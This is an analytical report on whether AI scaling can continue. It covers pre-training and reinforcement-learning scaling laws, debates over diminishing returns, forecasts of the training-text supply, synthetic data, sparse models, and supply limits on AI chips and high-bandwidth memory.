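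The paper also gives a formula for how much ordinary text an ideal observer would need to read to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. Using the corrected losses, the observer would need about 83 tokens for models trained with 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and about 126 tokens for models trained with 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. An observer who tested the models only on specialised knowledge might need fewer.

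The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap between the best models overall and the best in a fixed price range had narrowed, but that it was constant or growing when they used parameter counts as a rough stand-in for training compute. They limit their conclusion to models that learn to predict a fixed body of text, and say they are unsure about reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which change what a model learns from.

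### Orion, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 3

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI staff who had tried Orion, the company's next large model, found it a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. CFG describes similar leaks about Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also makes clear that Sutskever was talking about pre-training when he told Reuters that the gains from scaling had levelled off. But he also said that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever."

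OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, to a lukewarm reception. According to OpenAI's own figures, its small reasoning model o3-mini did better than GPT-4.5 on difficult maths and science questions and was far cheaper to use.

Anyone who accepted the scaling law should have expected a smaller improvement from GPT-4.5 than from GPT-4. GPT-4 used about 64 times as much compute as GPT-3. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's compute, but if a whole generation means roughly a hundredfold increase, half a generation means roughly tenfold. The corrected formula predicts that the step from GPT-3's compute to GPT-4's lowers the loss by about 0.09, and that a further tenfold increase lowers it by about 0.03, a third as much.

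The reports suggest that ten times the pre-training compute can produce an improvement that many users barely notice. For a company deciding whether to pay for that compute, this matters more than whether the scaling law held. The reports don't show that the law failed, and outsiders can't check whether it did without GPT-4.5's loss.

Willison (2024) drew a stronger conclusion, taking the lack of a convincing leap in the two years after GPT-4 as a sign that adding data, parameters and training time no longer worked as it had. He was introducing *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, which was more cautious and called it premature to declare model scaling dead.

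Google's account of Gemini 3, released in November 2025, points the other way. Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind and one of Hoffmann's co-authors, credited better pre-training and post-training. He wrote on X that the gain over Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen and that there were no walls in sight. Google didn't disclose the training compute of either model, so the better pre-training could have come from a larger run, or from cleaner data or a better design at the same scale. If the scale was the same, the improvement isn't evidence about returns to compute.

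The 2026 models don't resolve this. OpenAI called the run for GPT-6 Astra its largest, but it doesn't seem to have published a comparison with a smaller model trained by the same methods, which would show how much of the improvement came from size.

### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, who used to run the research group Cohere Labs, has made a broader case against scale. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she asked whether bigger is always better. She argues in her 2025 essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast.

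Hooker's main evidence is that small new models often beat much larger old ones. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) gives two of her examples: Meta's Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker also looked at two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and, according to Dubach, found that the trend was systematic.

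The difference in training compute between Llama 3 8B and Falcon 180B is smaller than their parameter counts suggest. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which gives about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute.

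Hooker still has a point. By the corrected scaling law, Falcon should have a loss of about 1.93 and Llama about 2.02, so Falcon should be clearly better. It isn't, so something the formula holds constant, such as data quality or the training method, must have outweighed Falcon's fivefold advantage in compute. The formula works only for models trained in the same way, so anyone who uses compute alone to compare models from different developers or years can easily rank them wrongly.

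But these examples can't show that a larger training run is wasted. Testing that would require comparing small and large models that the same developer built in the same way at the same time. In one such comparison, within the Llama 3 family, the larger models did better. A developer with better training methods can still use more compute to produce a better model.

Hooker's other objection is harder to answer. As Dubach summarises it, scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, but developers sell performance on actual tasks.

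### A test with a ceiling

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) tries to quantify diminishing returns in actual performance, using MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. It draws an S-shaped curve of score against training compute and concludes that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points.

That figure applies to the far end of the curve. He estimates a gain of about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at 10²⁵ FLOP, where the curve reaches a score of 90%. The gain falls to about 3 points at 10²⁶ FLOP and to less than 1 point beyond 10²⁷.

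The inputs are too weak to support numbers this exact. Shukla anchors the curve on two models. He gives Llama 3 70B about 10²⁴ FLOP, but Meta's figure of 15 trillion training tokens implies about 6 × 10²⁴. The other is Claude 4.1, whose compute Anthropic has never published. He also takes his exponent for compute, 0.34, from Hoffmann and colleagues, but in their formula 0.34 is the exponent for the number of parameters. The exponent for compute is about half as large, so he makes returns fall off too quickly.

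The bigger problem is that the curve has to flatten however much the models improve, because no model can score above 100%. Shukla's curve levels off near 95%. On that curve, a model that scores 90% can gain at most about five more points, even with unlimited compute.

Fogelson and colleagues show that how much models appear to improve depends heavily on the choice of measure. Any score with an upper limit must eventually level off, but often a closely related measure has no limit. A model that improves from 90% to 95% has gained five points, but it has also halved its error rate, and it could keep halving it. In their simple model, multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts the error rate by the same proportion.

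By one estimate, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. That estimate uses the scaling law's original constants, and the corrected ones give about 49 times. If compute grows fivefold a year, it would increase 49-fold in about two and a half years, enough to halve the error rate even without better algorithms.

Whether that is worth paying for depends on the customer. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants it to be right more often, so she has less to gain as its accuracy approaches 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest task the AI can complete with tolerable reliability, and she keeps benefiting from better models because tasks have no maximum length. Flat scores on a benchmark show that extra compute now barely helps models pass that benchmark, but they are weak evidence about longer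 or harder work.

### What the capabilities index can show

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks and is meant to avoid the ceilings of individual tests. It assumes that each model has a single underlying level of ability and that scores on each benchmark rise along an S-curve as ability increases. A statistical fit estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together. Once the best models reach the top of an easy benchmark, their scores on harder ones can still be used to measure differences in ability.

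Measured this way, progress at the frontier hasn't flattened. The annual rise of 14 points that Epoch AI found (6 for non-reasoning models) has been steady since September 2024. This still implies diminishing returns of a kind, because developers have been multiplying their compute each year to gain the same number of points.

Algorithms improved over the same period, so compute was not the only cause of the gains. If it had been, each tenfold increase in compute would have been worth about 20 points at the frontier, or about 9 among models that don't reason, since fivefold annual growth is 0.7 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three to six each year. On the same scale, physical compute accounts for about 59% of the growth in effective compute if the factor is three,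 and 47% if it is six.

The index can't show which split is right. Compute and algorithms have both improved steadily, so the trend in scores fits either one equally well, and it would also fit spending or the number of researchers. Fogelson and colleagues mention a strong correlation between the index and the logarithm of compute, but it has the same weakness.

Reasoning models score higher on the index partly because they use more compute for each answer. The index doesn't adjust for this, although it isn't training compute. The scores of models that don't reason rise more slowly, by 6 points a year, but that figure doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training either, because these models also benefit from better data and algorithms.

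To measure the effect of compute alone, a developer would have to train several models with the same data and methods but different amounts of compute, then score them all on the index. The large developers may well do this privately.

### How reinforcement learning scales

Reinforcement learning needs its own scaling laws because the model learns from its own attempts at problems rather than from a fixed body of text. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) presents what it calls the first large systematic study of this scaling. The study was done mostly at Meta and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips.

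They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems with checkable answers. They kept back 1,000 problems and, every 100 training steps, had the model attempt each of them 16 times. The share of correct attempts, R, followed an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

The letters have new meanings here. R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling it approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, a model has made 91% of its total gain at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times, after which more compute adds very little.

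The team tested whether they could predict the rest of a run from its early part. For runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, they fitted the curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and compared it with the results from the remainder. They then combined the best methods into a recipe called ScaleRL and trained for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of that run closely matched the second half.

The ceiling varied with the method. For example, computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision raised it from 52% to 61%. Other choices, such as the order of the problems, mostly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a developer that relied on small experiments could pick a method with a lower ceiling.

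The ceiling also depends on the model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that a much larger mixture-of-experts model matched the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, then surpassed it. A developer that stops building bigger base models therefore also gives up some of what reinforcement learning could add.

These results come from training runs far smaller than those at the frontier. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, about the number OpenAI used for Astra, uses 100,000 GPU-hours in one hour. The S-curve also may not be the right shape. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the curve usually flattens only well beyond the point where most training runs stop. A formula in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount, with no ceiling, fits the earlier part equally well. Both formulas forecast reliably in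 maths up to about twice the compute they were fitted to, and less reliably in coding and planning, but developers increase their compute tenfold at a time.

### Is reinforcement learning too inefficient?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that the easy gains from reinforcement learning are nearly over. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on AIME, a maths competition for American school students. Using 100 times as much compute to answer the questions raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At half the slope, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much compute to raise the score from 20% to 80%. A later chart for o3 fits this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase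 in compute.

He then compares this with pre-training. Two earlier estimates suggest that a 100-fold increase in training compute improves performance about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, its compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the 100-fold increase in pre-training compute that separated one GPT generation from the next.

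Developers could accept this while reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training compute. But xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. At that level, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord expected that the other large developers could make perhaps one more tenfold increase while adding relatively little to their total.

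His evidence is thin for such a strong conclusion. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, both series come from one company and one kind of maths test, and the millionfold figure is the product of two rough conversions. Khatri and colleagues' results also suggest that better methods could improve the slope or the ceiling.

In the forum discussion of the essay *How well does RL scale?*, a commenter called Jacob raised a more specific objection. Ord had linked the poor scaling to how little a model learns from each attempt, since it may get only one right-or-wrong signal after thousands of tokens. Jacob pointed out that if this inefficiency were constant, it would shift the whole curve sideways without making it less steep. The curve would become less steep only if learning became less efficient as training went on.

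Ord accepted this, and the two found a likely cause. In DeepSeek's training of R1, answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. When answers lengthen this way, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope. Developers could limit this by controlling the length of answers. Jacob also expected them to invest in more and better practice problems once compute became the larger expense. He guessed that reinforcement learning would need 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pre-training, whereas Ord's figures imply three times as many. A generation's worth of improvement would then take a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in compute, rather than the million-fold increase implied by Ord's figures.

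Another commenter argued that Ord was measuring the wrong benefit, because reinforcement learning raises the level a model can reach when it thinks for a very long time, and an older model could not reach that level however long it thought. Ord agreed that most of the benefit lay there. His concern is that users have to pay for the long thinking every time they ask a question, whereas a developer pays for training once. He also conceded that his closing line, which suggested that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, sounded stronger than he had intended.

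A third reply was that some skills can't be learned from existing text, so developers may give most of their compute to reinforcement learning even if it scales badly. In that case, how much performance improves on average with more compute matters less than whether developers can keep finding useful tasks to train models on.

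## Will training data run out?

Developers are adding compute far faster than people are writing new text. On current trends, the largest training runs would use up the public supply of text around 2028, or sooner if the models are sparse. Developers can make the supply last longer in several ways, but the published tests of those methods are far smaller than a frontier run.

### How much text a large run needs

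At the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, training compute is C = 0.3D², where D is the number of tokens, so

D = √(C / 0.3)

The amount of text needed therefore grows with the square root of compute. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which Epoch AI thinks will probably be feasible by 2030, would need about 800 trillion tokens. The same rule gives about 41 trillion tokens for Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the larger run would use 400 times the compute but need only 20 times the text.

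If compute grows fivefold a year, the text needed for training grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, a year. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) found that the training sets of large language models had grown about 2.4-fold a year, so developers have roughly followed this square-root rule.

### How much text exists

Villalobos and colleagues, most of whom worked at Epoch AI, estimated the size of the indexed web, the part that search engines can find. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. Their median estimate, after allowing for the uncertainty in each number, was 510 trillion.

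| Source | Median (trillion tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |

The figure for the whole web comes from a separate calculation, which multiplies the number of internet users in each year by the amount of text each one uploads, then adds up the yearly totals.

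Much of this text isn't worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues concluded from two filtering experiments that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making the model much worse. That leaves 51 to 204 trillion tokens of the indexed web. They then assumed that developers could train on the good text up to five times, which roughly offsets the loss from filtering. The often-quoted supply of 400 to 500 trillion tokens therefore counts a smaller body of text several times.

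Epoch AI's range for 2030, from 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, includes images, video and audio as well as text. The internet has roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, but the number of text tokens these are worth is very uncertain, and Epoch AI calls its conversion "an extremely rough guess". Its estimates run from 2 tokens per image or second of video, based partly on an experiment with tiny pictures, to 290, based on software that encodes images as tokens. The central guess of 22 gives about 440 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the indexed web contains.

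Epoch AI combines several generous assumptions to show how the total could reach 20 quadrillion tokens. It starts with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video, and supposes that this stock doubles by 2030. Filtering removes 80%, and the developer trains on the rest ten times, which gives 24 quadrillion. The range is wide because the calculation multiplies several uncertain estimates together.

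The 800 trillion tokens needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP are near the bottom of this range. Epoch AI estimates an 80% chance that the true supply lies within the range. If the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the supply has about a four-in-five chance of being large enough, provided that a model learns as much from a token of video as from a token of text.

### When the public text would run out

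Villalobos and colleagues forecast that a single training run would use the whole supply of public text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. That run would use about 400 trillion tokens and 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The median date still looks reasonable, since fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would reach that much compute in the spring of 2028. Some later papers cite the forecast as "2026", the early end of the range.

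If developers used five times as many tokens per parameter, to get smaller models that are cheaper to run, the text would run out about a year earlier, at 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The largest known training sets have grown about as fast as the forecast assumed. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. About a year later, Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and Meta used 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Llama 4 Scout's total equals 8% of the raw indexed web, or 20% to 80% of the usable part. The share of the web actually used is probably lower, because training sets also include material from other sources. OpenAI and Google didn't report the training set sizes for GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra, so their largest sets could be bigger than Meta's.

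### Sparse models need more text

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter comes from dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that sparse models will run short of data sooner. He starts from Meta's measurement that about 40 tokens per parameter was best for Llama 3 405B. From charts in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025), he estimates that a model that uses one in eight of its experts needs three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, or 120, and that one that uses one in 32 needs six times as many, or 240.

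If r is the number of tokens per active parameter, the earlier formula becomes D = √(rC/6).

| Tokens per active parameter | Grok 4's compute, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Trend for December 2026, 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (standard rule) | 41 trillion | 130 trillion | 820 trillion |
| 40 (Llama 3) | 58 trillion | 180 trillion | 1,200 trillion |
| 120 (one in 8 experts) | 100 trillion | 320 trillion | 2,000 trillion |
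| 240 (one in 32 experts) | 140 trillion | 450 trillion | 2,800 trillion |

At 240 tokens per active parameter, a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would use up 400 trillion tokens. The standard rule allows twelve times as much compute for the same number of tokens. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach the lower limit in late 2026, about a year and a half before the higher one. Sparsity accounts for a factor of six in the difference between the limits, and the Llama 3 measurement accounts for the remaining factor of two.

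Several other experiments support the direction of the effect. Abnar and colleagues at Apple trained models with between 0% and 98% of their experts inactive. At every compute budget, sparser models reached a lower loss, and the best of them had fewer active parameters, which left compute for more tokens. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports the same pattern for models that use about 8% of their experts, and finds that the best amount of data still grows roughly as the square root of compute. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) finds that the best number of active parameters falls as sparsity rises, at all five compute budgets tested. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) uses another team's published results and finds that the best number of tokens per active parameter rises steadily with the number of experts.

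The size of the effect is much less certain. Nesov read the factors of three and six off charts of experiments that used at most 10²¹ FLOP. Grok 4 used 500,000 times as much. Epoch AI thought that sparsity might lower the compute at which text runs out by a factor of at least ten, but left this out of its forecast because researchers poorly understood how sparse models scale.

A developer that runs short of text can also choose a denser model. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) finds that sparsity helps models memorise facts, but that their reasoning gets worse when they have too few tokens per parameter. With limited data, denser models reasoned better. A shortage would therefore first reduce the efficiency developers gain from sparsity.

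### Getting more from the same text

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train a larger model on what is available. Under the corrected scaling law, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with half the ideal amount of text and a model twice the ideal size would perform about as well as an ideal run with 8% less compute. With a tenth of the ideal text, it would perform about as well as an ideal run with a quarter of the compute. These estimates apply the formula far beyond its tested range, but they suggest that a moderate shortage would reduce performance only slightly. The larger model would also cost more to serve.

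Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), found that this helps, with diminishing returns. In their formula, R extra passes over U tokens are worth as much as a single pass over

U × (1 + R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

tokens of fresh text. R\* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If it were 15, for example, five passes would be worth 4.5 times the original text and sixteen passes would be worth 10.5 times. No number of passes could be worth more than 16 times. They also found that adding computer code to the training set could roughly double the useful data.

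In this formula, an extra pass over the data never hurts, but newer experiments show that it can. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens without limiting compute. After too many passes, the models began to memorise the text and their loss on new text rose. Beyond some size, larger models also did worse.

Two old techniques fixed this. The first was stronger weight decay, which discourages memorisation by pulling a model's parameters towards zero during training. The best setting for the largest models was more than 30 times the usual one. The second was to train several models separately and average their predictions. Kim and colleagues estimate that, with unlimited compute, combining the two techniques would match ordinary training on 5.17 times as much text. Serving several models at once would be expensive, but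 a single small model trained to imitate eight of them kept 83% of the benefit.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage from repeating text across hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters. Each extra pass through the text did more harm than the one before, especially in larger models. Past a certain compute budget, a developer with a fixed amount of text should therefore make the model larger and repeat the text less. In a test with 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a model with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes reached a lower loss (2.88) than one with 950 million parameters and seven passes (2.96), which was the best plan under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. Strong weight decay cut the damage from repetition by about 70%.

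Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, finds that if a developer has to pay for its text, then as the text gets more expensive, it becomes better to buy less of it and train on it more times.

In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (October 2026), Baron, Berman and colleagues tried to make extra compute keep improving models trained on just 100 million tokens. With an earlier method, the loss was lowest at about 10¹⁹ FLOP and rose with more compute. By adjusting weight decay and learning rate as the models grew, and averaging several models, they reached a loss of 3.27 at that budget and just under 3.20 with ten times as much compute. The standard rule for matching data to compute would call for 18 billion tokens at the larger budget, so they had less than 1% of that. Frontier developers are unlikely to face such a severe shortage.

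These results may not carry over to training sets hundreds of thousands of times as large. A commenter on Nesov's post suggested that a huge training set already repeats itself, because many of its documents express the same facts in different words. If so, extra passes might lose their value sooner. Another commenter replied that even repetitive text helps a model learn rare facts, which it may see only once in many billions of tokens. The discussion also cites a result from Muennighoff and colleagues in which training twice on the better half of a dataset beat training once on all of it, so repeating good text may be better than adding bad text. It should be fairly easy to test how the value of repetition changes with the size of the training set, at least up to a few trillion tokens.

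### Images, video and private text

Epoch AI thinks images, video and audio could plausibly triple the data available for training. If the need for data grows 2.2-fold a year, tripling the supply would postpone a shortage by about 16 months. Villalobos and colleagues put the stock of images and video at about 1,650 trillion tokens, nearly four times Epoch AI's central figure, but still concluded that it wouldn't prevent a bottleneck.

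There is little evidence that images and video can replace text. Developers already train on images so that models can understand them, and images made up 10–40% of the training data for some multimodal models. Epoch AI cites experiments in which models trained on both speech and text did better than models trained on only one. But it says there is little research on how training on one kind of data helps with another, so the gain for language or reasoning could be small.

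Private text is another large source. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, enough to delay a shortage by about a year and a half. But training on private messages would seriously violate users' privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. The data is also split among several competing companies, so no single developer could use it all.

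Copyright could also restrict the supply of public text. Epoch AI expects little effect on the total amount, because individual authors rarely sue and large publishers often sell licences. It thinks the restrictions would mostly affect books and news, which are among the best text available.

Paying people to write more training text would cost too much. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the typists' wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

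### Text written by models

Language models can write far more text than people can. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But a model trained on another model's output may learn the other model's mistakes and miss whatever that output leaves out.

If developers train several generations of models on text generated by earlier models, the output can become more uniform and less realistic, because each generation loses some of the variety in the original human text. Researchers call this model collapse. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies that found ways to reduce it, including mixing human text with synthetic text and making the synthetic text more varied. Developers can do both, so collapse is mainly a risk for those that rely on synthetic text alone or don't filter it.

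Filtering synthetic data works best when a program can check the answer. A developer can generate thousands of solutions to a coding problem, run them all and keep the ones that pass the tests. DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry, a system that solves geometry problems, entirely on synthetic data. The quality of an essay or a legal argument is much harder to check. If the checks are unreliable, generating more candidates eventually stops improving the data.

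Epoch AI has estimated how much compute it would take to generate synthetic training text. Suppose a model with N parameters writes the training text for a successor trained with ten times as much compute. By the compute-optimal rule, the successor has √10 times as many parameters, or about 3.2N, so training it takes 6 × 3.2N ≈ 19N FLOP per token. The older model normally needs 2N FLOP to write a token. Epoch AI assumes that the older model can write text good enough for the successor if it reasons step by step, using ten times the usual compute. Writing then takes 20N FLOP per token, about the same as training, so the total compute needed for the successor doubles. If training compute grows fivefold a year, this delays the successor by about five months.

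In 2024, Epoch AI and Villalobos and colleagues both considered synthetic data promising but found the evidence mixed. Epoch AI had not yet seen anyone use synthetic data successfully in pre-training a frontier model, so it left synthetic data out of its range for 2030.

### Practice tasks instead of text

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to check the answers, rather than more text. In maths and coding, software can generate many of the tasks and check the answers. Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for text by using compute that would otherwise go to pre-training. If it used half the compute in a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run, roughly the share xAI suggested for Grok 4, pre-training would need about 580 trillion tokens instead of 820 trillion.

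Practice tasks can replace text only if reinforcement learning teaches models new abilities. Nesov suspected in 2025 that it mostly brings out abilities that models already have from pre-training. He cited a paper that measured how many problems models solved at least once in a given number of attempts. Models did better after reinforcement learning when they had only a few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. Training for 450 steps instead of 150 didn't increase the number of attempts the original models needed to catch up.

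If this holds for much longer training, practice can make a model more reliable, but the range of tasks it can do at all still depends on pre-training, and therefore on text. Nesov acknowledged that larger runs might create new abilities, as they did for the game-playing program AlphaZero. The OpenAI model that disproved a mathematical conjecture in 2026 suggests that any such limit is high.

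## Can enough chips be made?

Chipmakers sell about 2.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before, while the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips partly because the leading developers have taken a growing share of that supply. On current trends, this could continue until about 2028 or 2029.

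### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. It prints circuits onto 12-inch silicon discs called wafers, each of which yields dozens of logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced printing machines. TSMC names each generation of its process after a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer process. Epoch AI estimates that a finished 3 nm wafer costs about $20,000.

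The next step is advanced packaging. In a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), TSMC joins the logic dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a single base. HBM consists of several dies of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, stacked so that data can reach the logic dies quickly. It is the most expensive part of an AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it.

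Manufacturers then test the finished chips and assemble them into servers. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC completes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the chip goes on sale and starts packaging about eight weeks before. Installation adds more time. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, needed about three months for it in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year.

### Which step is tightest?

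In 2025 the scarcest inputs were packaging and memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. They could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but could gain little CoWoS or HBM this way because hardly anyone else was using them. Epoch AI puts the chance that the four companies' demand exceeded total supply at about 0% for packaging and 5% for memory.

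Packaging has since become less of a problem. Industry estimates put CoWoS capacity at about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025, with about 100,000 expected by the end of 2026. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an industry analysis that calls packaging "tight but easing". The report finds that by May 2026 the worst shortages were in 3 nm logic wafers and memory. But analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because Google couldn't get enough CoWoS.

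Wafers can be in short supply even though AI chips used only 12% of them, because that figure covers both the 3 nm and 5 nm generations. Designers are moving their newest AI chips, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's TPUv7, to 3 nm. At the end of 2025, 3 nm wafers made up only about 40% of the combined output, and Apple and others were already using many of them. TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at or above 100% by the end of the year, partly because TSMC put off maintenance.

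There is also less left to take from phone makers than the 12% figure implies. Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026) reports that high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, made up 68% of TSMC's sales in the third quarter of 2026, against 21% for smartphones. If TSMC shifted all of its smartphone business to high-performance computing, sales in that category would rise by only about 30%.

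Prices suggest that memory is now the tightest bottleneck in chip production. SK Hynix's revenue reached a record $78.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. Revenue was 4.3 times as high as a year earlier, and about 80% of it was operating profit. The industry's DRAM output grew by only about a quarter in 2026, so if SK Hynix's volumes grew at a similar rate, its average price more than tripled. TSMC's revenue rose by 41% over the same period, but the comparison is imperfect because TSMC charges less than it could. CNAS reports that TSMC reserves some capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices.

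Producers' forecasts also suggest that memory will stay scarce for longer than TSMC's chips. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in April 2026 that the company's supply could meet demand in 2027, whereas SK Hynix expects a memory shortage through 2030.

### How long will the memory shortage last?

SK Hynix said with its quarterly results on 28 October 2026 that the memory shortage may last until 2030. It blamed the difficulty of the newest manufacturing processes and the time it takes to build factories. One of its new plants, which will cost $13 billion, won't start production until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026). The shortage may ease before then. In July the company's chief executive expected it to be worst in 2027, according to the headline of TechSpot's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027* (2026).

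Large customers have already reserved much of the supply. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that long-term agreements cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. 聯合新聞網's *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年 已與14家主要客戶簽長約* (2026) reports that the company has sold all its DRAM and HBM capacity through 2029, but it also quotes the company's own figure of 50% or more for 2027 and 2028, which is safer to rely on. The agreements are with 14 customers and typically last five years.

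SK Hynix said on its earnings call that limited supply would hold growth in the DRAM market to around 25% in 2027, according to 조 (2026), in *[컨콜] SK하이닉스 "메모리 공급 부족 2030년까지 지속 전망"*. This is a serious constraint because AI already accounts for more than half of DRAM demand. If AI uses half of all DRAM and total output grows by 25%, AI's supply can grow 2.5-fold in one year only if it takes all the DRAM now used in phones, computers and cars. After that, it could grow by only 25% a year.

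In practice the limit is lower, because a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. Designers can get around this limit by building chips that do more arithmetic with each gigabyte, but they have been putting more HBM into every new generation.

TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'* (2026) points out that memory makers have reasons to predict a long shortage, since they need to talk up future profits and reassure investors that AI isn't a bubble. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that some investors worry heavy spending on data centres could eventually leave the DRAM market with too much supply.

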